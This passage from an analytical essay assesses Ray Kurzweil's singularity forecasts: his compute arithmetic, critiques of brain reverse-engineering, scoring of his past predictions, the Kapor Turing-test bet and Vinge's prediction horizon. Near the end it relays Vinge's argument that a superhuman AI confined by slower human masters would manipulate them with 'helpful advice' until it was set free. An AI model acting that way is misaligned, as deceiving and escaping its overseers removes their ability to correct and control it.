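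Kurzweil has since been loose with the estimate, though he has kept the 2029 date. He told Science Friday that he had put human ability at "about a trillion" calculations per second. If he meant the whole machine, that is a ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure, and graphics cards passed it years ago. If he meant a trillion per dollar, a $1,000 machine would reach a tenth of the 2005 figure.

### The arithmetic behind 2045

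The calculation for the singularity takes up a few lines of the 2005 book. Kurzweil assumes that by about 2030 the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, enough to buy a billion machines at $1,000 each. In the early 2030s each of those machines performs 10¹⁷ calculations per second:

- machines bought in a year: 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second;
- all living people: 10¹⁰ brains × 10¹⁶ = 10²⁶ calculations per second.

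Machines and people are then equal, but Kurzweil says this is not yet the singularity because it does not profoundly expand human intelligence. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A year's spending on computing would then buy 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He sets the date for the singularity at 2045.

The prices in this calculation do not match the rest of the book. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings. To fit between 2031 and 2045, they would have to occur every five and a half months, but Kurzweil says elsewhere that computing power doubles about every year. In his appendix, the figure reaches 10²⁶ in 2049. At sixteen months per doubling, it would reach that level in the 2070s.

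He could answer that hardware is only half of the progress, since he said in the October 2024 interview that software had improved as much as hardware. If the two gains multiply, effective computing per dollar doubles every eight months, and the last date in the table moves from 2074 to 2049. That is close to the original date, but it depends on decades of software gains that the 2005 calculation did not include.

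The choice of a billion is also hard to defend, because Kurzweil does not derive it from anything. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* and describes it as an extrapolation from hardware combined with a guess about how much computing would greatly disrupt society. Kurzweil also treats calculations as units of intelligence, but nobody knows how much more intelligent a civilisation becomes when its computers do a billion times more arithmetic.

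### Where the software would come from

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called fast hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, and described two ways to get the software. The first was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, until computers understood written language, which he expected by the 2010s. The machines could then read all the world's literature. The second, which he called the "most compelling scenario", was to reverse engineer the brain.

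The work would begin with scanning the brain. Researchers could freeze the brain of a dying person, preferably just before death, and examine it one thin slice at a time. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells could travel through a living person's capillaries and record every connection from close up. Scientists would then work out what each region computes and write a program to do the same. They could run it on circuits millions of times faster than neurons and improve on the original. Kurzweil said in an early statement to Edge's *THE SINGULARITY* that engineers would devise the models for future computers "largely by understanding how the brain works".

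He thought the job was manageable partly because the human genome is small. It contains about 800 million bytes, which he says compress to 50 million because so much of it repeats. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) examined his dispute over this with the biologist P. Z. Myers. Both men agreed that nobody could reverse engineer the brain from the genome alone, but they disagreed about whether the genome's size shows how complex the brain can be.

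The genome limits how much information a body inherits, but an adult brain contains much more than it inherited. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that interaction with the world multiplies the brain's complexity more than ten millionfold. A compact description of a newborn's brain would leave out nearly everything the person later learned, including language.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software step in Kurzweil's argument in an article for *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software, which people can get by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They did not expect the first approach to succeed by 2045 without a huge acceleration in neuroscience.

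The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons. They called this slowdown the complexity brake. Each generation of computer chips helps engineers design the next, but on their account each discovery about the brain adds to what a theory has to explain, so exponentially better instruments need not produce exponentially better understanding.

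Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem either. Allen and Greaves used the example of a bird, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. A wiring diagram of the brain would leave out the same information.

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen seemed not to have read his book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He also accused Allen of the pessimism of scientists who are so absorbed in the next problem that they cannot imagine the tools later generations will have. His main argument was again that the brain must repeat a small number of designs many times, because the genome could not hold the instructions if every circuit had its own design.

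The 2005 book gives a better answer by arguing that a system can be simpler to describe than its parts. For example, a model of how the whole pancreas regulates insulin is easier to build than a detailed model of one of its insulin-producing cells. If brain regions are like this, neuroscientists can keep finding new details in neurons without making the software harder to write.

That may be true of some regions, but Allen and Greaves have so far been closer than Kurzweil to the truth about the speed of neuroscience. Kurzweil expected complete and highly detailed maps of the human brain by the third decade of this century. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but no such map of a human brain exists.

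### Language models without a map of the brain

Their victory mattered little for AI. A large language model starts as a network of simple units whose connections have random strengths. A training program shows it enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the connections so that it predicts the next piece of text better. The units are loosely modelled on neurons, an idea from the 1940s, but nobody had to scan a brain or discover how people understand a sentence.

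Allen and Greaves argued that Kurzweil's timetable would "absolutely require" much faster progress in brain science, as quoted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*. The timetable did not require this, because engineers took the third way and built AI from scratch, where the complexity brake does not apply in the same form. Lincoln Cannon, a writer on transhumanism, was closer to right. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he replied to Allen that people can simulate systems they do not understand. He expected brain scans to make that possible, but text did instead.

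Kurzweil's reasoning has held up in part. His preferred source of software, the reverse-engineered brain, contributed little. The other source he described in 2001, machines that read, looks much more like what happened, except that he expected computers to learn to understand language before they read everything, whereas language models learned to understand it by reading.

Kurzweil was right about the importance of computing power. According to Christopher Wink's notes on the 2024 book, Kurzweil thought computation was the key ingredient of intelligence, while his mentor, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, thought in the 1990s that it was algorithms. In the October 2024 interview, Kurzweil said large language models appeared when they did because computing had become cheaper. Much of the history of machine learning supports him. Researchers had used neural networks for decades, but the networks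 became far more capable once people could afford to train very large ones.

But Kurzweil derived his date from a different argument, the comparison with the brain. If software follows whenever computing becomes plentiful, the brain's 10¹⁶ calculations per second have no special role, and a text-trained model might need far more or far less. The date still looks reasonable in late 2026 partly because of luck, since his price forecast was too optimistic and the software did not come from where he expected. He deserves more credit for the general bet. By his account, about 80 percent of the experts at a Stanford conference around 2000 agreed that machines would reach human level but thought it would take a hundred years.

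### Connecting brains to the cloud

Unlike AI development, a merger requires a theory of the brain, because a device that adds to a person's thoughts has to send signals that the person's particular brain can use. The complexity brake therefore still gives reason to doubt Kurzweil's 2045 date for the merger, though it no longer gives much reason to doubt his 2029 date for human-level AI.

MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports a lecture in which Kurzweil said that in the 2030s, robots the size of molecules will enter the brain through its capillaries, without surgery, and link it to the cloud. The 2024 book says they will connect to the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, and that layers of virtual neurons will extend it. He compares this with a smartphone, which already extends people's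 minds but can take five or ten seconds to produce an answer. With a direct link, the answer would come to mind, and people would not know which part of their intelligence had supplied it.

Existing implants are more limited. In October 2024 Kurzweil mentioned two paralysed patients who could control a computer through implants from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-interface company. He acknowledged that operating a computer is not the same as having access to one's own mind. The patients send commands out of the brain, while his plan also requires ideas to enter it in a way that feels like remembering.

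In 2001 Kurzweil called the basic abilities needed for brain-scanning nanobots essentially feasible, with only size and cost left to solve, and he expected the robots by around 2030. No working robot of this kind exists. Falling computer prices help with the cloud end of a brain-to-cloud connection, but they do little to help a machine travel safely through a capillary or interpret a neuron's signals. Doctors would also have to test such devices on healthy people, which usually takes years.

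The best reply on Kurzweil's behalf is that human-level AI will do this research from 2029 onwards, much faster than people could. If so, the merger date would depend on when human-level AI arrives and on how much intelligence alone can speed up experiments on living brains.

### Whether the merged person is still you

The philosopher Susan Schneider has a different objection, which would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) presents an extract from one of her articles alongside Kurzweil's view. She warns that microchips replacing parts of the brain might not support consciousness at all. Even if they do, she writes, after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you." People who enhance themselves radically might end their own lives without knowing it.

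Kurzweil, who advises the brain-interface company Subsense, answers in the same feature that people made AI and that using it to think is a way of "expanding who we are". He considers this kind of expansion the definition of being human. His answer defends enhancement as natural for the species, but it does not address Schneider's question of whether a particular person still exists afterwards.

He had stated the problem more sharply himself in 2001. The atoms in a body change constantly, so he suggested that a person is a pattern, like the shape water makes flowing around rocks in a stream. Then he imagined that someone scans his brain while he sleeps, builds a working copy, and cheerfully tells him that his old brain is no longer needed. He would wish the copy well but would not agree that it was him.

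Next he imagined surgeons replacing his neurons a few at a time with artificial equivalents. At every stage he feels like himself, and his friends agree that he is. But the end result is the same as making a copy and destroying the original, so gradual replacement seems to kill him too. By that logic, though, he is already dying all the time, because natural turnover replaces the material of his body bit by bit. He left the puzzle open.

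The pattern theory is a weak defence against Schneider. Replacing neurons with exact equivalents preserves the pattern, but multiplying someone's intelligence a millionfold changes it enormously. Kurzweil would do better to rely on continuity. An adult has little in common with the infant he or she once was, yet few people doubt that they are the same person. The merger he describes also adds to the brain instead of replacing it, so the original brain could survive as a tiny fraction of the new mind. Whether that would be enough for the person to survive depends on what a person is, which no experiment is likely to settle.

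If Schneider is right, the 2045 forecast could still come true in the sense that very intelligent beings would exist who remembered having been human. But the merger would not let people keep up with machines, and keeping up is the main reason Kurzweil finds the prospect attractive.

### His position in 2026

Kurzweil still expects human-level AI by 2029 and a merger between humans and AI by 2045. He defines AGI more strictly than usual, as AI that matches the best human at everything. In 2024 he told BBC Science Focus (*Here's how strange 2050 will be*) that 2029 was starting to look conservative, but he saw no reason to change it. In a 2026 interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, summarised in TeamDay's *Why Ray Kurzweil’s 30-Year Predictions Keep Landing*, he said that 2026 would bring many things that resemble AGI but that "we really won't be convinced" yet. He thinks people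 might be convinced in 2027 or 2028, and that everyone will accept it by 2029. Some company leaders expect AGI sooner or say the singularity is already here.

Kurzweil has kept 2045 as the date of the singularity but lowered his estimate of how much it will multiply human intelligence, from a billionfold to a millionfold. He told TIME's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil* that the billionfold increase would come by the 2040s, and a critical chapter in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the same figure for 2045. His 2024 book gives the figure as "many millions-fold". In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said a millionfold and called that estimate conservative. The measures may differ a little, since the 2005 calculation compared all the machines bought in a year with all of humanity, while the recent statements concern what each person gains.

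In October 2024, Diamandis asked Kurzweil why the singularity would take another sixteen years if AI matches every human by 2029 and keeps doubling. Kurzweil replied that machines with superhuman abilities in the 2030s would be remarkable but would not be the singularity, which requires people to merge with AI. He answered "No" when asked whether self-improving AI would cause a sudden intelligence explosion, and said that progress would be exponential. These answers explain why he dates the singularity to the merger, but they give no separate reason for choosing 2045 over 2040 or 2060.

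According to TeamDay's summary of the 2026 interview, Kurzweil said the next ten years "will get us to my definition of singularity", with everyone at least a thousand times more intelligent. Taken literally, that puts the singularity around 2036, but the same summary says he still predicts 2045.

The thousandfold figure has a precedent in the 2024 book, which says that once people connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s, the artificial part will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings, or one a year from 2026 to 2036, and ten more by 2045 would make a millionfold at a slightly faster pace. Both forecasts can therefore lie on one curve, and the conflict is over which point on it counts as the singularity. The singularity comes about nine years early if a thousandfold gain is enough, but not until the 2050s if it takes the billionfold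 gain Kurzweil forecast in 2005.

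## How Kurzweil's earlier predictions turned out

Kurzweil's admirers often answer doubts about his dates by citing his record, which they say is 86 percent correct. Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, included the number in the full title of a 2026 newsletter, *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. The figure comes from Kurzweil's own scoring of his predictions, and independent volunteers who scored the same predictions gave him about half that percentage.

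### Where the 86 percent comes from

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The entirely and essentially correct predictions together make 127, or 86 percent of the total. The entirely correct ones alone make up 78 percent.

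The 147 predictions are only the ones Kurzweil made for one year in one book. In *Futurist predictions*, a review of forecasters' records, the software engineer Dan Luu shows that Diamandis has presented them as all the predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within the next year or two. He thought this fair because the book gave its predictions by decade. But some predictions in this group needed generous definitions as well as extra time. For example, he had written that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In 2010, he got close to twelve by imagining someone at a desk and counting the printer along with the phone, camera and headset in their pockets. He expected multi-core processors to take the total past a dozen soon, since he counted each core as a computer.

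He also graded some of the 115 generously. One prediction had personal computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings". He marked it correct, citing music players worn on sleeves, computers in hearing aids and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, but a phone carried in a pocket is hardly embedded in the jacket. He had a better case for "Most portable computers will not have keyboards", which critics had called false. The full sentence described devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions, so it was reasonable to count phones as portable computers.

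Other futurists also rate their own forecasts highly. The blog post *More on technological forecasting accuracy* reviews forecasts for 2025 that its author helped make in the 1990s, and rates 66 percent of them correct and 22 percent essentially correct.

### Armstrong's assessments

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to score Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered and nine took part. Each rated statements in a separate random order on a five-point scale from true to false. The nine produced 531 ratings in total; one person rated all 172 statements and another only 10. Volunteers on another site, Youtopia,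 also rated the statements, but they could choose which ones to rate, so their results are weaker evidence.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. He asked volunteers to rate 105 statements, presented in random order, on the same five-point scale. He received 3,078 ratings from 34 people, 24 of whom rated every statement.

| Who scored | Predictions for | True or weakly true | In between | False or weakly false |
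|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

In Kurzweil's row, the first column combines "correct" and "essentially correct", and the middle column shows his "partially correct" answers. In the other rows, the middle column shows where the assessor could not decide. About half of all ratings for 2019 were a flat "false".

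The assessors of the predictions for 2019 often disagreed. For each statement, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the ratings, which measures how far they spread around their average. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and 2 if half the panel chose "true" and half "false". The standard deviation averaged 0.97, so a typical rating was about one step on the scale from the panel's average. The assessors disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the claim that computing is everywhere, so that a student's lack of a computer is rarely an issue. People could easily read "everywhere" and "rarely" in different ways. The panel was unanimous on only five statements, and rated all five false.

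### Why the scores differ

Lateness explains little of the gap. Counting predictions that were a year or two late added only eight percentage points to Kurzweil's figure, and Armstrong was just as lenient, because he counted any statement that had come true by 2011.

How the predictions are interpreted matters much more. Armstrong told assessors that a prediction had to be something a reader in 1999 could have used to their advantage, and that they should not give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil judged his predictions by what he said he had meant. When a critic said his prediction that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" was false, he answered that most new image sensors had stacked circuits. That was a real use of the technology, but few readers in 1999 would have taken "commonly used" to mean image sensors.

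The two men also divided the text differently, and splitting it into more predictions can raise or lower the forecaster's score. Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors reported marking the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for half of a prediction about roads that had not changed. Splitting hurt him on virtual reality, because all five unanimous failures for 2019 concern the same expected technology, lifelike remote contact through images and touch, and one mistake was therefore counted five times.

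Kurzweil could object that the volunteers did not know which products were on sale, and some probably didn't. But ignorance seems very unlikely to explain most of the 44-percentage-point gap, since these people follow technology closely enough to volunteer. Armstrong could test the objection by showing them Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to score the predictions again.

Armstrong's rule is better for deciding how far to trust a new forecast, because a reader today has only the forecast's words, not Kurzweil's later explanation of them. By that standard, 42 percent is still a respectable score for fairly specific statements about life ten years ahead. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Nobody knows how well another informed person would have done with the same questions, and some of the hits were easy, such as the highest-rated prediction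 for 2019, that a human underclass would still be an issue.

### Four predictions

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the 1980s, Kurzweil correctly predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The prediction named an event and a deadline, so judging it takes no interpretation.

Some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 clearly failed. He expected phone calls to routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, projected through displays worn at the eye, and a fully convincing artificial environment for the sense of touch to be widely available. Every assessor who rated these statements called them false, and they are still false in 2026.

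Some of Kurzweil's predictions came true late. He predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said he was off by a few years. Both had a point. The fastest machine in late 2010 ran at about an eighth of the predicted speed, but speeds were doubling about every year, so an eightfold shortfall would take about three years to make up. IBM's Sequoia reached the predicted speed in 2012, at least in theoretical peak performance. Kurzweil's prediction that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech took longer to come true. The first phone apps appeared in 2009, but one reader of Armstrong's results judged in 2020 that translation had become good enough for ordinary conversation only in the previous few years.

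Kurzweil's prediction that computers would disappear was too vague to score. Marcott's *Prediction*, an item on MIT's alumni site, quotes him as saying in a 2005 talk that by 2010 "computers will disappear". He meant that they would be small enough to embed in everyday things. The prediction was false if taken literally, and on a loose reading it means little more than that digital devices would become smaller, smarter and more popular. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that smartphones were already on sale when he spoke, so on the loose reading computers had disappeared before he made the prediction.

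### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has made one forecast about machine intelligence under rules that he cannot reinterpret alone. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

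Turing left the length of the conversation and the skill of the judges open. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out what the two men agreed. A committee made up of one representative of each side and a third member chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each foil for two hours, which adds up to 24 hours of interviews. The foils may not have help from a computer. The machine must then pass two tests:

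- at least two of the three judges take it for a human;
- when the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

The second test is harder than it looks. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart and each guesses at random which one is the machine, at least two of them will be wrong 84 percent of the time, so the computer will usually pass the first test. But it will also finish near the bottom of the ranking fairly often, as any of the foils might. A session includes at least three such trials, and the committee decides how many the computer has to win.

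Kurzweil has been strict about claims that a program has passed the Turing test. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed. Kurzweil found the program lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

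The claims have since become much stronger. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 percent of the time. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reports 56 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same instructions and 23 percent for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. *Cultural Competence in Context* (September 2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. Judges correctly identified the machine in 17 of 36 games, got it wrong in 16 and could not decide in three.

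None of these results settles the bet. Some of the conversations in the American research lasted 15 minutes, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. The bet gives each judge two hours with each candidate, which is enough time to return to earlier answers and look for contradictions in an invented life story. Kapor's side will also have a say in choosing the judges. However, GPT-4.5 is nearly two years old, and newer models are much more capable.

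The bet remains open as of December 2026. Kurzweil may call a session before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money, so a machine may be able to win some time before anyone arranges the test. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have put his chances at 85 percent.

In his 2010 review, Kurzweil wrote that if a computer passed the Turing test in 2033, Kapor would win the money but Kurzweil's vision would still be "essentially correct", because sceptics like Kapor thought he was wrong by centuries. This is a fair reply to those sceptics, but he had just used the same phrase for predictions that were a year or two late, and here he applies it to one that would be four years late.

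Winning would also prove less than it seemed to in 2002. Researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, a Cambridge University centre for AI research. A program could pass for an ordinary person in conversation and still fall well short of Kurzweil's definition of AGI, which requires matching the best human at everything.

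### What the record implies for AGI and the merger

Kurzweil's 115 correct predictions amount to far fewer than 115 separate pieces of evidence. For example, he separately predicted that portable computers would become more common, get lighter and thinner, and lose their moving parts, but all of these changes depended heavily on better and cheaper electronics. His record is good evidence that he was right about that trend, so it supports the part of his argument in which computing power becomes cheap enough for human-level AI. His date of 2045 also depends on what AI Impacts calls a guess about how much computing would disrupt society, and predictions about laptops or phones can't test that guess.

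His accuracy also seems to fall the further ahead he predicts, from 42 percent at ten years to about 24 percent at twenty. The comparison is rough because different panels judged different statements. Still, he published the 2029 forecast thirty years ahead and the 2045 forecast forty years ahead, both longer than the periods tested.

Some readers of Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil's predictions will come true, but later than he expects. If everything arrives ten years late, human-level AI comes in 2039 and the merger in 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the dates become 2059 and 2085. Armstrong doubted that any such rule would hold, and AI since 2020 supports him. Machines that hold a convincing conversation have arrived roughly on Kurzweil's schedule, but the virtual reality he expected by 2019 has not arrived.

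The kind of technology may therefore matter more than the number of years. One reader who had graded Kurzweil's earlier predictions thought he was much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he overestimated how much would change. After skimming the predictions for 2019, the reader thought this seemed even truer of them. That is mildly encouraging for his forecast of human-level AI, which depends mostly on software once the computing power exists. The merger, however, needs a new device that works inside the body and that healthy people agree to use. His worst failures for 2019 also involved devices that connect people's senses to machines, and those only had to be worn.

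## The claim that the future becomes impossible to foresee

Kurzweil makes dated forecasts, which anyone can check when the date arrives. Vinge's idea of a prediction horizon implies that such forecasts will eventually stop working. His argument is much stronger when applied to the details of the future than to its general direction.

### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge ran into the problem as a young writer. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" was about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence, but he never wrote the important sequel, which would have been about the first enhanced human. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his account of trying something similar. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist can tell readers that a character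 is a genius, but also has to invent the character's plans, which can be no cleverer than what the novelist can think of.

By 1993 Vinge thought that science-fiction writers in general felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led to something unknowable quite soon. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

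- After a certain point, minds greater than ours will shape events.
- We cannot model such minds well enough to know what they will do.
- Therefore we cannot foresee events after that point.

The first premise requires that greater minds both exist and have influence. If everyone ignored a brilliant machine, the future would remain about as predictable as before.

The argument for the second premise uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov. If you could always predict its next move, you could play as well as it does by making that move yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must sometimes fail to predict its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* distinguishes this general rule from the rule about novelists, which it calls Vinge's Law.

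Novelists can make a character seem smarter than they are themselves. They can spend a month on a reply that the character gives instantly, and a detective's creator knows from the start who committed the crime. These techniques only make a character fast or well informed. They would be enough to portray Vinge's "weak superhumanity", but they don't supply an insight that the author could never have had.

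### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky accepts the second premise but rejects the conclusion. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to think it would play well. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes more sure of how the game will end, even though the program's next move becomes harder to predict. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty.

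*Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of an amateur watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The amateur would guess the same next move for either player, because he can only look for the best move he can see, but he can still sensibly bet on Kasparov to win.

Arbital gives a more exact version. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer who has no idea which it will choose gives each a 5 percent probability. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. The observer has the same forecast for each program's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests a strong idea that the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

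So the second premise can be true while the conclusion is false. Vinge's argument depends on the further assumption that people can foresee events only by predicting the decisions behind them, and chess is a clear counterexample.

Chess is also an easy case because everyone knows that Deep Blue is built to win. A spectator who did not know whether a program was built to win, lose or prolong the game could not predict the result. Forecasting a world run by greater minds would require some knowledge of their goals. A mind has a reason to keep its current goals, since a future self with different goals would stop pursuing them. That stability would make forecasting easier, but only if the forecaster knew what the goals were. Several powerful minds with conflicting goals would be harder to predict than one.

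Some forecasts about greater minds are possible even when their goals are unknown. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Energy, materials and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so one can expect greater minds to acquire them. This forecast is important but limited, because it does not cover how much they would leave for anyone else.

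### What greater minds could not do

The outcome of a contest depends on more than intelligence. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program with an estimated rating of about 3,500. The essay estimates that AlphaZero would play like someone rated 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1,000 higher than their opponent is expected to score 99.7 percent of the available points.

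The general point is right, but the numbers are probably stated too confidently. Chess programs trained specially to play without a queen have since beaten strong human players in fast games. An observer may know that a large enough material advantage will defeat a more intelligent opponent but misjudge how large it must be.

Physics sets firmer limits on prediction. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that this makes reliable long-range prediction impossible for any mind. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. However, AI Impacts also notes that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they cannot predict its course. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London at noon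 on 1 July 2040, but it will almost certainly be higher than the average for January.

Vinge could reply that all these examples overstate how much we would understand. In a 2008 interview, published posthumously in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he compared people to a goldfish, which could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing. A goldfish does not know that a game is being played, so it cannot predict who will win.

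The programmer Hal Finney (1998) had already answered a similar comparison with insects on Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. Insects understand nothing about human society, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that works fairly well on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans with nets, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. Finney concluded that people might predict the parts of superhuman behaviour they have to deal with, without understanding the thoughts behind it.

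His examples leave out the cases where the insect's model fails. A butterfly that avoids every net has no warning that a farmer is about to plough up its meadow, and the ploughing matters far more to its survival than the nets do. But people, unlike butterflies, can reason about minds in general, including minds that don't exist yet, as Vinge did whenever he wrote about superhuman intelligence.

When critics pressed him, Vinge (1998) gave a milder version of his claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he had no business speculating about the world afterwards, but enjoyed it. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Yet Vinge later told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable" to people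 living before superhuman intelligence, a claim much harder to defend than the milder one.

### Kurzweil's account of life beyond the horizon

Kurzweil also compares the singularity to an event horizon, but he describes what lies beyond it in detail. In his 2005 book, people live as long as they want, no distinction remains between human and machine, and intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter so that it can compute. The *Epilogue* (2005) puts the capacity of the civilisation of 2099 at 10⁶⁰ calculations per second and the limit for the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that "We cannot say with confidence what life will be like after the Singularity", but a few pages later he forecasts that ordinary matter will become "computronium", matter that computes as densely as physics allows.

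One of Kurzweil's two explanations, which he also gave in his reply to Kelly, is that seeing past the horizon is difficult but not impossible. He argues that people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, just as physicists can reason about what happens inside a black hole without having been there.

The comparison with black holes makes his forecasts seem better supported than they are. Physicists reason about the inside of a black hole with equations that they have tested thoroughly outside one. Kurzweil relies on extending trends in computing capacity. If those trends continue, we can estimate roughly how much a future civilisation could compute, but we can infer very little about what it would choose to compute. His computronium forecast also assumes that the civilisation would keep wanting more computing power. That is fairly reasonable, since computing power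 serves so many purposes, but a civilisation might also value forests or decide that it had enough computers.

Kurzweil's other explanation is that the horizon exists only for people who have not enhanced themselves. He calls our framework "currently limited" and stresses "currently", because he expects the merger to improve our ability to understand. People in 2045 may therefore understand their own lives, but that does not help anyone in 2026 foresee them.

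### Unforeseeable and uncontrollable

Discussions of the horizon beyond which the future cannot be foreseen often fail to distinguish three claims: that nobody can foresee the details, that nobody can foresee the broad outcome, and that nobody can control it. Vinge's argument supports the claim about details well. It supports the claim about the broad outcome only to the extent that people don't know what greater minds will want or how much power they will have.

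Predicting an outcome is different from controlling it. An amateur playing Deep Blue can foresee the result but cannot change it. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be in ten seconds but can keep it in play by reacting as it comes. A reader commenting on *You can't predict a game of pinball* pointed out that the better someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. So people could remain in charge of a future they could not foresee, provided they could notice and correct mistakes in time.

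In 1993 Vinge described the singularity as a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and argued that locking up a superhuman machine would fail. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. A year for the prisoners would feel like about 32 seconds to the masters.

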